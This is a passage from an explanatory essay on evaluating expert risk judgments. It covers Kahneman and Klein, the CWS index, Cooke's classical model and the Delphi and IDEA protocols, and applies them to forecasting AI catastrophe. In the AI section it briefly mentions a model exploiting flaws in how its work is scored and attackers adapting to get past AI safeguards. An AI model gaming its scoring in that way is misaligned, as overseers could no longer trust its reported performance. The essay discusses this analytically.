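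But the amateurs had received equally prompt feedback on every deal they played, so prompt feedback can't be enough. They may have played too few deals, paid less attention to the results or had less talent. Keren compared existing groups of players, so his study can't separate these explanations. The two conditions are necessary for skilled intuition but don't guarantee it. Kahneman and Klein give another example in baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed but were still swayed by their looks.

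Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein tell of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Kahneman and Klein class long-term political forecasting with stock picking, as a task at which nobody can become skilled. Their evidence was Tetlock's 2005 study, in which specialists forecast no better than well-read amateurs. They attributed this to an unpredictable environment, but weak incentives or poor methods could also have produced those results. The IARPA tournaments, which began two years after their paper, found lasting differences in skill at political forecasting. Most tournament questions resolved within a year, so this finding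 doesn't refute their claim about long-term forecasting. It does suggest that politics can be regular enough for people to learn to forecast it three months ahead, but not twenty years ahead.

The two conditions also apply only to intuition, which Kahneman and Klein understand as recognizing a pattern stored in memory. Someone who looks up a base rate or works through a calculation relies less on remembered patterns, so a lack of feedback is a strong reason to distrust an expert's hunch about a risk but a weaker reason to distrust their analysis of it.

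### Confidence, experience and reputation

Experts often can't tell when they have moved from a task they have mastered to one they haven't. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. A financial analyst may have had years of good feedback on judging whether a company will sell its products. The same analyst may then feel just as sure when judging whether its shares are underpriced, a different task with much worse feedback.

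Other people's confidence in an expert may be no better a guide. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether respected experts give more accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people working in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, biosecurity and ecology, whose experience ranged from almost none to decades. Participants described their backgrounds to one another, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they and each of the others would do on questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed the group's answers and answered again.

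The participants agreed closely about who would do well. Across all the workshops, their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, even though some groups were strangers who had heard only introductions of about a minute. In every workshop, people with more years of experience received higher ratings. Publications and qualifications were each statistically significantly associated with the ratings in only two of the six workshops.

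These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between peer rating and accuracy ranged from 0.39 in favor of the highly rated experts to 0.22 against them in the first round of answers, and from 0.47 in their favor to 0.12 against them after discussion. None was statistically significant. With one slight exception, the group's average answer after discussion was about as good as, or better than, the answers the most highly regarded person had given beforehand.

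Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications, track records and experience are often poor guides to performance. But they tabulate correlations between accuracy and peer ratings only, so their evidence about experience is indirect. Their evidence about qualifications is weaker still, because qualifications were only loosely related to the ratings.

The results are also compatible with the respected experts being slightly more accurate. Each workshop had between 13 and 25 participants, too few to detect a modest correlation. The average of the six first-round correlations, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.19 in favor of the respected experts, just short of statistical significance. Five to ten questions also give only a very rough measure of each person's accuracy, which would make any true correlation look smaller. Even so, a correlation of 0.19 would account for only about 4%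 of the differences in accuracy.

### An index that needs no correct answers

If confidence and reputation are poor guides, an organization needs another way to test its experts, often without knowing the correct answers. One way is to check whether they judge the same case the same way twice. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The formula always gave the same answer to the same case, and it was almost always more accurate than the clinician whose judgments it was based on.

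Consistency isn't enough, since someone who gives every case the same answer is perfectly consistent. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), David Weiss and James Shanteau combined consistency with discrimination, the ability to respond differently to different cases. They called the result the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index:

$$CWS = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}} = \frac{\frac{r}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\bar{x}_j-\bar{x})^2}{\frac{1}{k(r-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{r}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)^2}$$

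The expert judges $k$ cases, each $r$ times. Here $x_{ij}$ is the $i$-th answer to case $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ is the expert's average answer to that case, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the answers. The numerator is large if the expert's average answers differ widely between cases, and the denominator is large if the expert's answers to the same case differ.

Suppose four inspectors each judge four chemical plants twice, without realizing the files repeat. The plants' true chances of a serious leak in the next ten years are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

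| Inspector | Plant 1 (10%) | Plant 2 (20%) | Plant 3 (30%) | Plant 4 (40%) | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, 12 | 18, 22 | 28, 32 | 38, 42 | 333 | 8 | 41.7 |
| Ben | 2, 18 | 12, 28 | 22, 38 | 32, 48 | 333 | 128 | 2.6 |
| Cara | 23, 25 | 24, 26 | 24, 26 | 25, 27 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Dev | 38, 42 | 28, 32 | 18, 22 | 8, 12 | 333 | 8 | 41.7 |

Ana's average for plant 1 is 10 and her average over all plants is 25. The squared gaps between her four plant averages and 25 are 225, 25, 25 and 225, which add up to 500. Multiplying by two answers per plant and dividing by three gives a discrimination of 333. Each of her answers is 2 points from her average for that plant, so the eight squared differences add up to 32. Dividing by four gives an inconsistency of 8.

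Ben's averages are the same as Ana's, but his answers vary so much that any one of them is unreliable. Cara is the most consistent of the four but barely distinguishes the plants. The index doesn't use the true risks, so Dev gets the same score as Ana even though he ranks the plants in exactly the wrong order.

This limit is serious for risk judgment because an expert can score very well while underestimating every risk by half. Multiplying all of an expert's answers by the same number leaves the index unchanged, so an inspector who halved all of Ana's estimates would also score 41.7. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) accept that a high score doesn't guarantee correct answers. They hold that all good judges will score highly, but so will some bad ones.

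They also checked how closely the index follows accuracy when the answers are known. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, with every problem appearing twice, and twelve experienced golfers each made 42 putts at a target. People's rankings on the index correlated with their rankings on accuracy at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. Rankings by closeness to the group's average answer correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.70 and 0.89. Weiss and colleagues think consensus works when people do the task reasonably well, as they did here. If a whole profession shares a mistake, the people who make it would score well on agreement with colleagues.

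Neither task involved estimating a risk, but other researchers have used the index for that. Weiss and colleagues cite a study of professionals judging patients' risk of arm disorders. Trained ergonomists scored higher than students and than members of other professions who regularly make the same judgments. Lee (2012) notes that the test takes time because the tester has to ask the same or very similar questions repeatedly. It also works badly on memorable cases. An expert who has publicly put the chance of a nuclear war at 10% will remember the number when someone asks again.

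### When expert judgments of safety risk are valid

Major accidents are too rare to give most safety experts the practice that Kahneman and Klein say skilled judgment requires. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, asked whether these experts' judgments still deserve special weight. They reviewed research from several fields and considered three possible advantages: experts might have information that others lack, understand the causes of accidents better, or be good at forecasting.

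Rae and Alexander find little support for the first advantage. In one study, insurance underwriters judged the risk of death from various causes only slightly better than laypeople did, even though the underwriters worked with mortality data. Rae and Alexander report that this small advantage disappears when nobody yet knows the answer. When accidents are rare, the few past cases may also differ from the next one, and knowing about them can make experts overconfident.

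Rae and Alexander consider general forecasting skill plausible but suspect that superforecasters may just know more about politics and current affairs. In the later competition that Atanasov and Himmelstein analyzed, political knowledge was only weakly related to accuracy, which gives some reason to doubt this. Rae and Alexander's stronger objection is that only past performance can identify people with this skill, and rare disasters provide too little of it.

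Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms". An engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold a load that no one has ever placed on it, because the answer depends on a few physical laws. Experts' advantage shrinks when there are more relevant influences, or when it is unclear how many there are. Scientists can estimate how much a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will warm the planet, but they have less of an advantage in predicting how governments will respond.

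Some safety targets are too strict for anyone to check. Suppose a standard allows one failure in a million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a machine meets it, an engineer would have to run it without failure for about three million hours, or 340 years. Rae and Alexander say that even the least demanding failure rates in standards for safety-critical systems are too low to demonstrate. Experts who estimate such risks never learn whether they were right. On this account, their probabilities are endorsements of the design and the process that produced it.

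The evidence against experts is weaker than the conclusion may suggest. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight studies comparing expert and lay judgments of risk, none of which measured whose judgments were more accurate. Nobody has shown that safety experts have an advantage, but this doesn't prove that they have none. One remedy Rae and Alexander propose is for experts to describe risks and the strength of the evidence instead of giving a single number. This would avoid false precision, but it could also bring back phrases too vague to score for accuracy.

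### The two conditions applied to AI

AI specialists make some forecasts that meet the two conditions and others that clearly don't. Forecasts of how a new model will score on an existing test are among the most likely to meet them. A researcher who writes down a prediction before each evaluation can learn the result within days and do this dozens of times a year, using the scores of earlier and smaller models as a guide. This should teach an attentive person how far to trust their own probabilities, although only a test can show whether a particular AI expert has learned it.

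Even here the environment is only partly regular. A new training method could break the relationship between a model's size and its score. If a model saw the test questions during training, its score misrepresents its ability. So a researcher might become very good at predicting scores but remain poor at judging what a model with a given score could do in the world.

Experts get worse feedback when they judge whether a safeguard will keep criminals from misusing a model over the next year. Attackers change their methods in response to the safeguard, so signs that were reliable last year may no longer be. Breaches that go unnoticed are left out of the record, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. An expert could learn to be overconfident from that record, much as the physician did.

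Estimates of AI catastrophe fail the second condition, and nobody knows whether they meet the first. No expert has seen a case, so twenty years of experience in AI includes no practice at this task. Warnings also affect the outcome. If developers take precautions after an expert gives a 20% chance of disaster, and no disaster follows, no one can tell whether the estimate was too high or the precautions worked. Statistical formulas can't make up for the missing experience either, because they need a set of similar cases with known results.

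Rae and Alexander's conclusion would still give AI experts a role. A researcher may understand why a particular training method leads a model to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. That knowledge deserves weight, but it covers only one step on the way to a catastrophe. Estimating the full risk also requires judging what companies, governments and future systems will do over many years, which is much more like predicting the response to climate change than calculating the load on a beam.

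If expertise is fractionated, people who are good at the short-term tasks may feel more confident about catastrophe than they should. It is harder to say whether they would also be more accurate, and the same doubt applies to any test of experts that uses calibration questions from their field. In Tetlock's 2005 study, some of the calibration that experts showed inside their specialty carried over to other subjects, but Tetlock could eventually check the answers to all of those questions. No one can yet check whether good calibration on test scores carries over to estimates of catastrophe.

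## The view that experts should be tested on questions from the field at hand

Roger Cooke's method tests experts as well as consulting them. Alongside the study's main questions, the analyst asks about ten calibration questions from the same field, and experts who do well on these get more weight in the final estimate. Cooke developed the method at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It is called the classical model, after classical statistics, because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that data can support or undermine.

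Cooke agrees with Tetlock that experts should earn trust through scored answers, but he takes the questions from the field at hand. This fits Kahneman and Klein's point that someone can be expert at one task and poor at a closely related one. His method also needs far fewer people than a forecasting tournament. In an interview with Nane and Hanea (*Building on Foundations*, 2021), Cooke said the Good Judgment Project's way of finding superforecasters takes too much time and too many experts for problems in science and engineering, where a typical panel has about ten members. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) still treats the two methods as related, since picking the top 2% of forecasters amounts to giving the other 98% a weight of zero.

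### How the test scores an expert

For each question, the expert gives three figures, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first figure, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. If the question is how many Salmonella infections a Dutch province recorded last year, an expert might say 40, 90 and 200. The three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

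Once the true answers are available, the analyst counts how many fell into each interval. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula for how far the actual counts depart from this:

$$r = 2M\sum_{l=1}^{4} s_l \ln\frac{s_l}{p_l}$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions, $s_l$ is the share of true answers that fell into interval $l$, and $p_l$ is the share one would expect (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). An empty interval adds nothing. If the shares match exactly, $r$ is zero. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get an $r$ at least this large by chance:

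$$\text{Cal} = P(\chi^2_3 \ge r)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which $r$ approximately follows when there are many questions. A higher score is better, unlike with the Brier score.

Suppose Eva answers ten questions and her counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Each outer interval contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each inner one contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The four contributions add up to 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives an $r$ of 0.89. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 83% of the time, so Eva's calibration score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect match would require counts of 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, and counts must be whole numbers.

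Hugo's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so his 90% intervals missed six of the ten answers. His outer intervals contribute 0.538 each and his inner ones −0.162 each, which makes $r$ about 15. A well-calibrated expert would hardly ever do this badly, so Hugo's score is about 0.002.

The score penalizes intervals that are too wide much more gently. An expert whose intervals contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, still gets 0.55. So the method needs a second score to discourage experts from playing safe. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are. For a single question it is

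$$\text{Inf} = \sum_{l=1}^{4} p_l \ln\frac{p_l}{g_l}$$

where $g_l$ is the share of the whole range of possible answers that interval $l$ takes up. The analyst averages this over the questions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets the range by taking the lowest and highest figures that any expert gave, stretching it to include the true answer if necessary, and adding a margin (usually 10%) at each end.

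On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets about twice as much. The score depends on how the probability is spread within the interval as well as on the interval's width. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 does as well as the second expert, despite an interval three times as wide, because they put almost half the probability between 15 and 17.

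### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w = \begin{cases}\text{Cal}\times\text{Inf} & \text{if } \text{Cal}\ge\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table adds a third expert, Finn, and shows the weights before the analyst applies any cut-off. The information scores are invented.

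| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 41% |
| Finn | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 59% |
| Hugo | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | Under 1% |

Equal weighting would give each of them a third of the weight. Finn overtakes Eva because his probabilities are more concentrated, but Hugo's are the most concentrated and he gets almost no weight. He would need an information score above 200 to match Eva. Among 322 experts from earlier studies, Hanea and Nane found no score above 3.81. Information can therefore change the order of experts with similar calibration, but it can't make up for very poor calibration.

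To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score and keeps the one that gives the combined estimate the highest product of calibration and information. A cut-off between 0.002 and 0.39 would remove Hugo, and a cut-off of 0.83 would leave only Eva. Cooke includes this step because, in the long run, experts can then get their best expected score only by answering honestly. In practice, the cut-off often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

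The combined estimate is a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, warn against the common shortcut of averaging the quantiles. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities and shows that the experts disagree.

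### Performance weights against equal weights

Calibration questions take work to write, so weighting experts by their answers is only worthwhile if it works better than weighting them equally. Colson and Cooke compared the two methods across 33 studies done between 2006 and March 2015. Clients included the British government, the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the subjects ranged from volcanic eruptions to the spread of Asian carp into Lake Erie. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts and answered 7 to 17 calibration questions.

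Performance weighting won in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke scored it on the same questions that had set the weights. This is weak evidence, because the weights had been fitted to those questions. For a harder test, they set the weights using 80% of the questions, scored the result on the rest, and averaged over every possible split, of which there are 45 in a study with ten questions. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies on this test. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 1 in 1,000.

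One of the seven cases in which performance weighting did worse was a study of surgical procedures. It had looked clearly better when scored on the same questions that set the weights, but it did worse on the held-back questions, no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights.

Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42. If the studies are independent, the chance of that many wins without a real difference is about 1 in 5 million. They probably aren't entirely independent. For example, six of the original 33 concerned grants meant to get more children into health insurance.

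These wins are on the product of the calibration and information scores. On calibration alone, equal weighting did better on the questions held back, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 in the 49 studies. Performance weighting won because its distributions were much more concentrated, about twice as informative in the original 33 studies. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small because calibration scores within a single panel often differ by a factor of thousands. That seems fair for someone who needs a usable estimate of nitrogen runoff. A government that mainly fears being surprised might still prefer the wider, better-calibrated distribution, and it can't use the product of the two scores to make that choice.

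Performance weighting also improved single best guesses, although the method doesn't reward their accuracy. Across the 49 studies, the simple average of the experts' medians had about 1.6 times the error of the median of the performance-weighted distribution. More than half of this improvement came from using the median of an equally weighted distribution instead of the average of the medians, which requires no calibration questions. Performance weighting cut the remaining error by roughly a fifth. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) has since extended the record to 530 experts and 580 calibration questions.

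### Few questions and unstable weights

With only ten questions, the calibration score can be too lenient. An expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, whose 90% intervals missed four of the ten answers, gets a calibration score of 0.10. That is above 0.05, the usual threshold for a statistical test, although a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1% of the time. The two results differ partly because the score compares all four counts, not just the misses. The score also uses a chi-squared approximation, which is poor for ten questions. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) proposes a test that doesn't use this approximation.

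Small differences in the score can be meaningless. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% intervals on ten questions and differed only in four of their medians. The first expert scored 0.83 and the second scored 0.39, because the second's four medians were exactly right and the formula counts an exact hit as falling below the median. Hanea and Nane conclude that one shouldn't call the first expert much better calibrated. But the weights are proportional to the score, so the first expert would receive about twice the second's weight.

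Cooke replies that real experts usually differ by far more than this. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In the larger set of 49 studies, only 133 of the 516 experts scored above 0.05. Ten questions are enough to identify someone like Hugo, and excluding such people may be most of what the method achieves, but ten are too few to rank the remaining experts. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions for a workshop of a day or more, instead of the original eight to ten.

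The weights can also change drastically with the choice of questions. In a 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero (no influence on the estimate) to 100% (sole influence), depending on which three questions were left out.

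Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but don't validate the particular weights in any one study. Their remedy is to check how much the combined estimate changes when the analyst removes a question or an expert. Hanea and Nane report such a check on an earlier ice-sheet study, in which only two experts had any weight. Removing either of them made little difference, but removing one of the experts with zero weight cut the combined calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3, because every expert's figures help to set the range of possible answers. A client who hears only that two experts supplied the estimate would therefore not know that the other experts also affected it.

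More questions should make the weights steadier, but they don't guarantee a better result. Colson and Cooke found almost no correlation (0.01) between the number of calibration questions in a study and the advantage of performance weighting on questions held back. The best expert's calibration score correlated much more strongly with that advantage (0.50). The method seems to help most when a panel already contains at least one very good judge of uncertainty.

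### The dispute over cross-validation

Cross-validation means using some questions to set the weights and others to score them, and the result depends on how one does it. Robert Clemen, an early critic, removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the new combination on the question he had removed. Performance weighting did better in only 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily have been luck.

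Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weighting, and Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weights, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined forecast of heads rises to 68%. The test then scores this forecast on the missing tail, which the forecast gave only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse, so the forecast for each question gives the most weight to whoever did worst on it.

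The example shows a bias, but also a weakness in the weights. Neither expert knew anything useful about the coin, yet a single toss changed their weights from equal to a ratio of four to one. On a new toss of a fair coin, the 68% forecast would favor the correct side half the time. On average it would still do slightly worse than a 50% forecast, but by much less than Clemen's test suggests.

Cooke told Nane and Hanea that this bias roughly accounts for the gap between Clemen's result and the much higher success rate in later studies. That is hard to establish, because Clemen used different studies, all from before 2006. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng also reached mixed results, finding a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke object that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ widely from those the standard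 software produces. Colson and Cooke used code by Justin Eggstaff that they had checked against that software. Eggstaff's own analysis of 62 studies had favored performance weighting in 45. The best-checked evidence therefore supports Cooke, but much of it comes from Cooke and people who work with him.

### Whether score differences are noise

If one expert scores better than another because of a good day or a lucky set of questions, weighting experts by their scores rewards luck. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis and test it by scrambling the experts' answers. For a panel of 15 people who each answered ten questions, a computer creates the first scrambled expert by drawing one of the 15 answers to each question at random. It creates the next from the remaining answers, and continues until it has used them all.

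Scrambling keeps every answer but breaks the link between answers from the same person. If some people are consistently good, the real panel should contain higher scores than a typical scrambled one, because scrambling mixes their answers with everyone else's. Otherwise, the two panels should look similar.

Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three studies. It did so in 20, and it beat the median scrambled panel in 42. They estimate that about a fifth of the panels might still contain no real differences.

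This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others within a session. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes equal weighting, which they say assumes that experts don't differ. But someone can accept that experts differ and still weight them equally because they think ten questions measure the differences too poorly. Settling that requires a direct comparison of the two weighting methods, which the scrambling test doesn't provide. The test also doesn't show whether experts who do well on the calibration questions will do well on the study's actual questions.

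### Calibration questions for AI risk

The 49 studies cover subjects as varied as airport safety, terrorism and food prices after Brexit, but not AI. Applying the method to AI would require good calibration questions. Hanea and Nane consider the best ones to be predictions about the same subject whose answers arrive soon after the session, and past results from a neighboring subject to be a last resort. Analysts often have to compromise. In one case, no data existed on how a certain parasite would affect a certain kind of oyster, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Calibration questions for AI catastrophe would also have to come from neighboring subjects, but these would be much less closely related.

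Unpublished evaluation results are probably the easiest source of questions. Before releasing its findings, a testing institute could ask experts what percentage of a new set of hacking tasks a model completed. Such questions have precise answers, and the institute could write many of them. However, skill at predicting test scores may not extend to predicting harm. The analyst would also have to exclude anyone who had seen the results, which might include some of the people who know the model best.

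Questions about incident counts relate more closely to harm. An analyst could ask how many voice-cloning fraud cases a national police force will record in the next quarter. The answer depends on how many victims report the crime and how the police classify it, so an expert could score well by understanding police statistics.

Uplift trials measure how much an AI model helps novices with a specific step toward disaster, such as a laboratory procedure relevant to biological weapons. Researchers randomly give some novices access to the model and compare their performance with that of a group without access. An expert could predict the completion rate in each group. Questions about these rates bear directly on misuse, but trials are slow and expensive. An analyst could get several questions from one trial by asking about each stage of the procedure, though an expert who misjudged the model would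 probably get most of them wrong.

The same problem could affect a test about AI. The calibration score assumes that each correct answer falls into its interval independently of the others. But one wrong assumption about the pace of progress could put eight correct answers out of ten above an expert's 95% quantile and bring the score close to zero. Mixing questions about capabilities, safeguards, adoption and misuse would help.

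The field could also build up a stock of questions, as volcanologists have done with a published catalogue of calibration questions from years of repeated studies. Anca Hanea, a mathematician who has run expert judgment studies since 2009, told Vorbach in an interview in *Structured Expert Judgment* that her team recruits a few insiders who supply unpublished experiments and then take no part in the study. Hanea also keeps individual scores confidential, which might persuade prominent AI researchers to take the test without fear of public embarrassment.

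### Why good scores might not carry over to catastrophe

Cooke's standard reply to people who doubt that calibration questions represent the real ones is to ask whether they would give equal weight to two experts, one accurate and informative on the calibration questions and the other massively overconfident. Most people would say no if the calibration questions were about this year's Salmonella cases and the real ones were about next year's, but the answer is much less clear if the calibration questions were about test scores and the real ones were about human extinction. Hanea told Vorbach that no theorem shows that performance on one set predicts performance on the other. She and Nane also cite studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe involves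 many judgments about such dependence.

A further difficulty is that the method works with continuous quantities, while "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2050?" has a yes-or-no answer. Hanea and Nane say an analyst shouldn't mix the two types, and that a version for yes-or-no questions would need many more calibration questions. One could ask instead how many people AI will kill by 2050. But suppose two experts expect few deaths unless there is a catastrophe, and one puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% while the other puts it at one in a million. Both would give low figures for all three quantiles, so their answers wouldn't reveal this important disagreement.

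The analyst's conventions would then determine how bad the worst case could be. The model spreads each expert's last 5% of probability between the 95% quantile and the top of the range, which is usually just above the highest figure that anyone gave. Any outcome beyond that range gets a probability of zero. An analyst could also ask for a 99.9% quantile, but the true answer should exceed it only once in a thousand questions, so a test of 15 questions would provide almost no evidence of whether experts had placed it correctly.

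Experts also have less incentive to be honest on the real questions. The scoring rule rewards honesty on the calibration questions, because those determine the experts' weights. An expert who works for an AI company, or campaigns against one, could answer those honestly and then skew their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Cooke recalls only one expert in all his studies whose business interests seemed to influence the answers, but probably few of those studies involved as much money as AI does.

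To limit such bias, Hanea asks experts for the inputs to a risk model, so that they can't easily work out which answers would produce the conclusion they want. For AI misuse, the inputs might include how many people attempt an attack each year, how much an AI model improves their chances and how often the authorities stop them in time. Calibration questions could test experts on quantities like these. Someone would still have to decide how the inputs combine into a probability of catastrophe and whether the risk model leaves out an important route to it. Good scores on the inputs would be little evidence that those decisions were correct.

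## The view that the procedure matters more than the person

Most organizations that need a risk estimate can't wait for experts to build a track record, and many would struggle to write good calibration questions. Researchers who design elicitation protocols, which are fixed procedures for questioning experts and combining their answers, instead plan for familiar errors. Experts tend to give intervals that are too narrow, stay close to the first number they hear, defer to senior colleagues, and read the same question differently from one another without noticing. An organizer can include a step to counter each of these errors, and ordinary experts may then do well enough.

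Two findings from earlier sections support this view. The Good Judgment Project's largest gain came from its formula for combining forecasts. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, groups that had discussed a question nearly always did about as well as, or better than, their most highly regarded member had done alone. A protocol also leaves a written record of each estimate and the reasons for it, so an outsider who doubts the conclusion can find which estimate they disagree with.

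### Three protocols and the errors they target

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, usually in writing. The organizer then shows everyone the group's answers and reasons without names and asks the questions again, often for two or three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using the method. Anonymity reduces conformity and deference to status, and repeated rounds remove disagreements that exist only because people misunderstood a definition.

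The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi in which the experts also talk to each other. Its developers include Mark Burgman and Anca Hanea, whose work on testing experts appeared in earlier sections. The name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the background material and makes a private estimate, with written reasons.
2. Discuss: the group goes over the estimates, concentrating on the largest disagreements.
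3. Estimate: each expert privately makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the organizer combines the second estimates.

For each quantity, an IDEA organizer asks experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first keeps experts from starting with a best guess and adding a little on each side. Experts choose their own confidence level because people are bad at producing a 90% interval when asked for one.

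Since experts choose different confidence levels, the analyst has to make their intervals comparable. Suppose an expert gives a range of 20 to 60, a best guess of 40 and a confidence of 60%. A common convention stretches the distance from the best guess to each end in proportion, here by 90/60, which gives a 90% interval of 10 to 70. This is a rule of thumb, and it depends on the expert's 60% being accurate.

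The Sheffield framework, which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield, ends with one probability distribution that the whole group accepts. The experts first make private judgments, and a facilitator then leads a discussion of the differences. They then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so an expert can accept the result and still privately disagree with it. Unlike averaging, this lets a good argument count for more than a bad one. But the experts know who said what, so a forceful speaker can sway the result, which also depends heavily on the facilitator.

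| Step | Error it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private first estimates | Following the first or most senior speaker | Experts who read the same sources may share an error |
| Anonymous feedback | Deference to status | People may move toward the average for no good reason |
| Discussion | Overlooked evidence and different readings of the question | Confident speakers may persuade better-informed ones |
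| Limits before the best guess | Intervals that are too narrow | Experts may still choose timid limits |
| Private second estimates | Defending a first answer to save face | Busy experts may just repeat it |
| An average of the answers | Letting one person decide | It ignores the quality of the arguments |
| An agreed distribution | An average that nobody can defend | The group may settle for a compromise |

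Private first estimates matter because averaging only cancels errors that differ between people. If each expert's error has a typical size of $\sigma$ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of an average of $n$ experts is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If each expert is typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, the average of nine experts is typically off by about 7 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they talked first or all trust the same report, the average is typically off by about 15 points, and a thousand more experts would only reduce this to about 14.

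### Whether discussion and second estimates improve accuracy

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. The evidence therefore favors having some structure, but Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. These counts don't measure the size of the benefit, and many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions instead of specialists judging a risk.

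The Good Judgment Project ran a larger test of discussion by randomly assigning people to teams, but whether the teams helped depends on whether the score accounts for timing. Burgman and colleagues' workshops are harder to interpret because they compared a group's average after discussion with one person's answer before it, so averaging alone could explain the difference.

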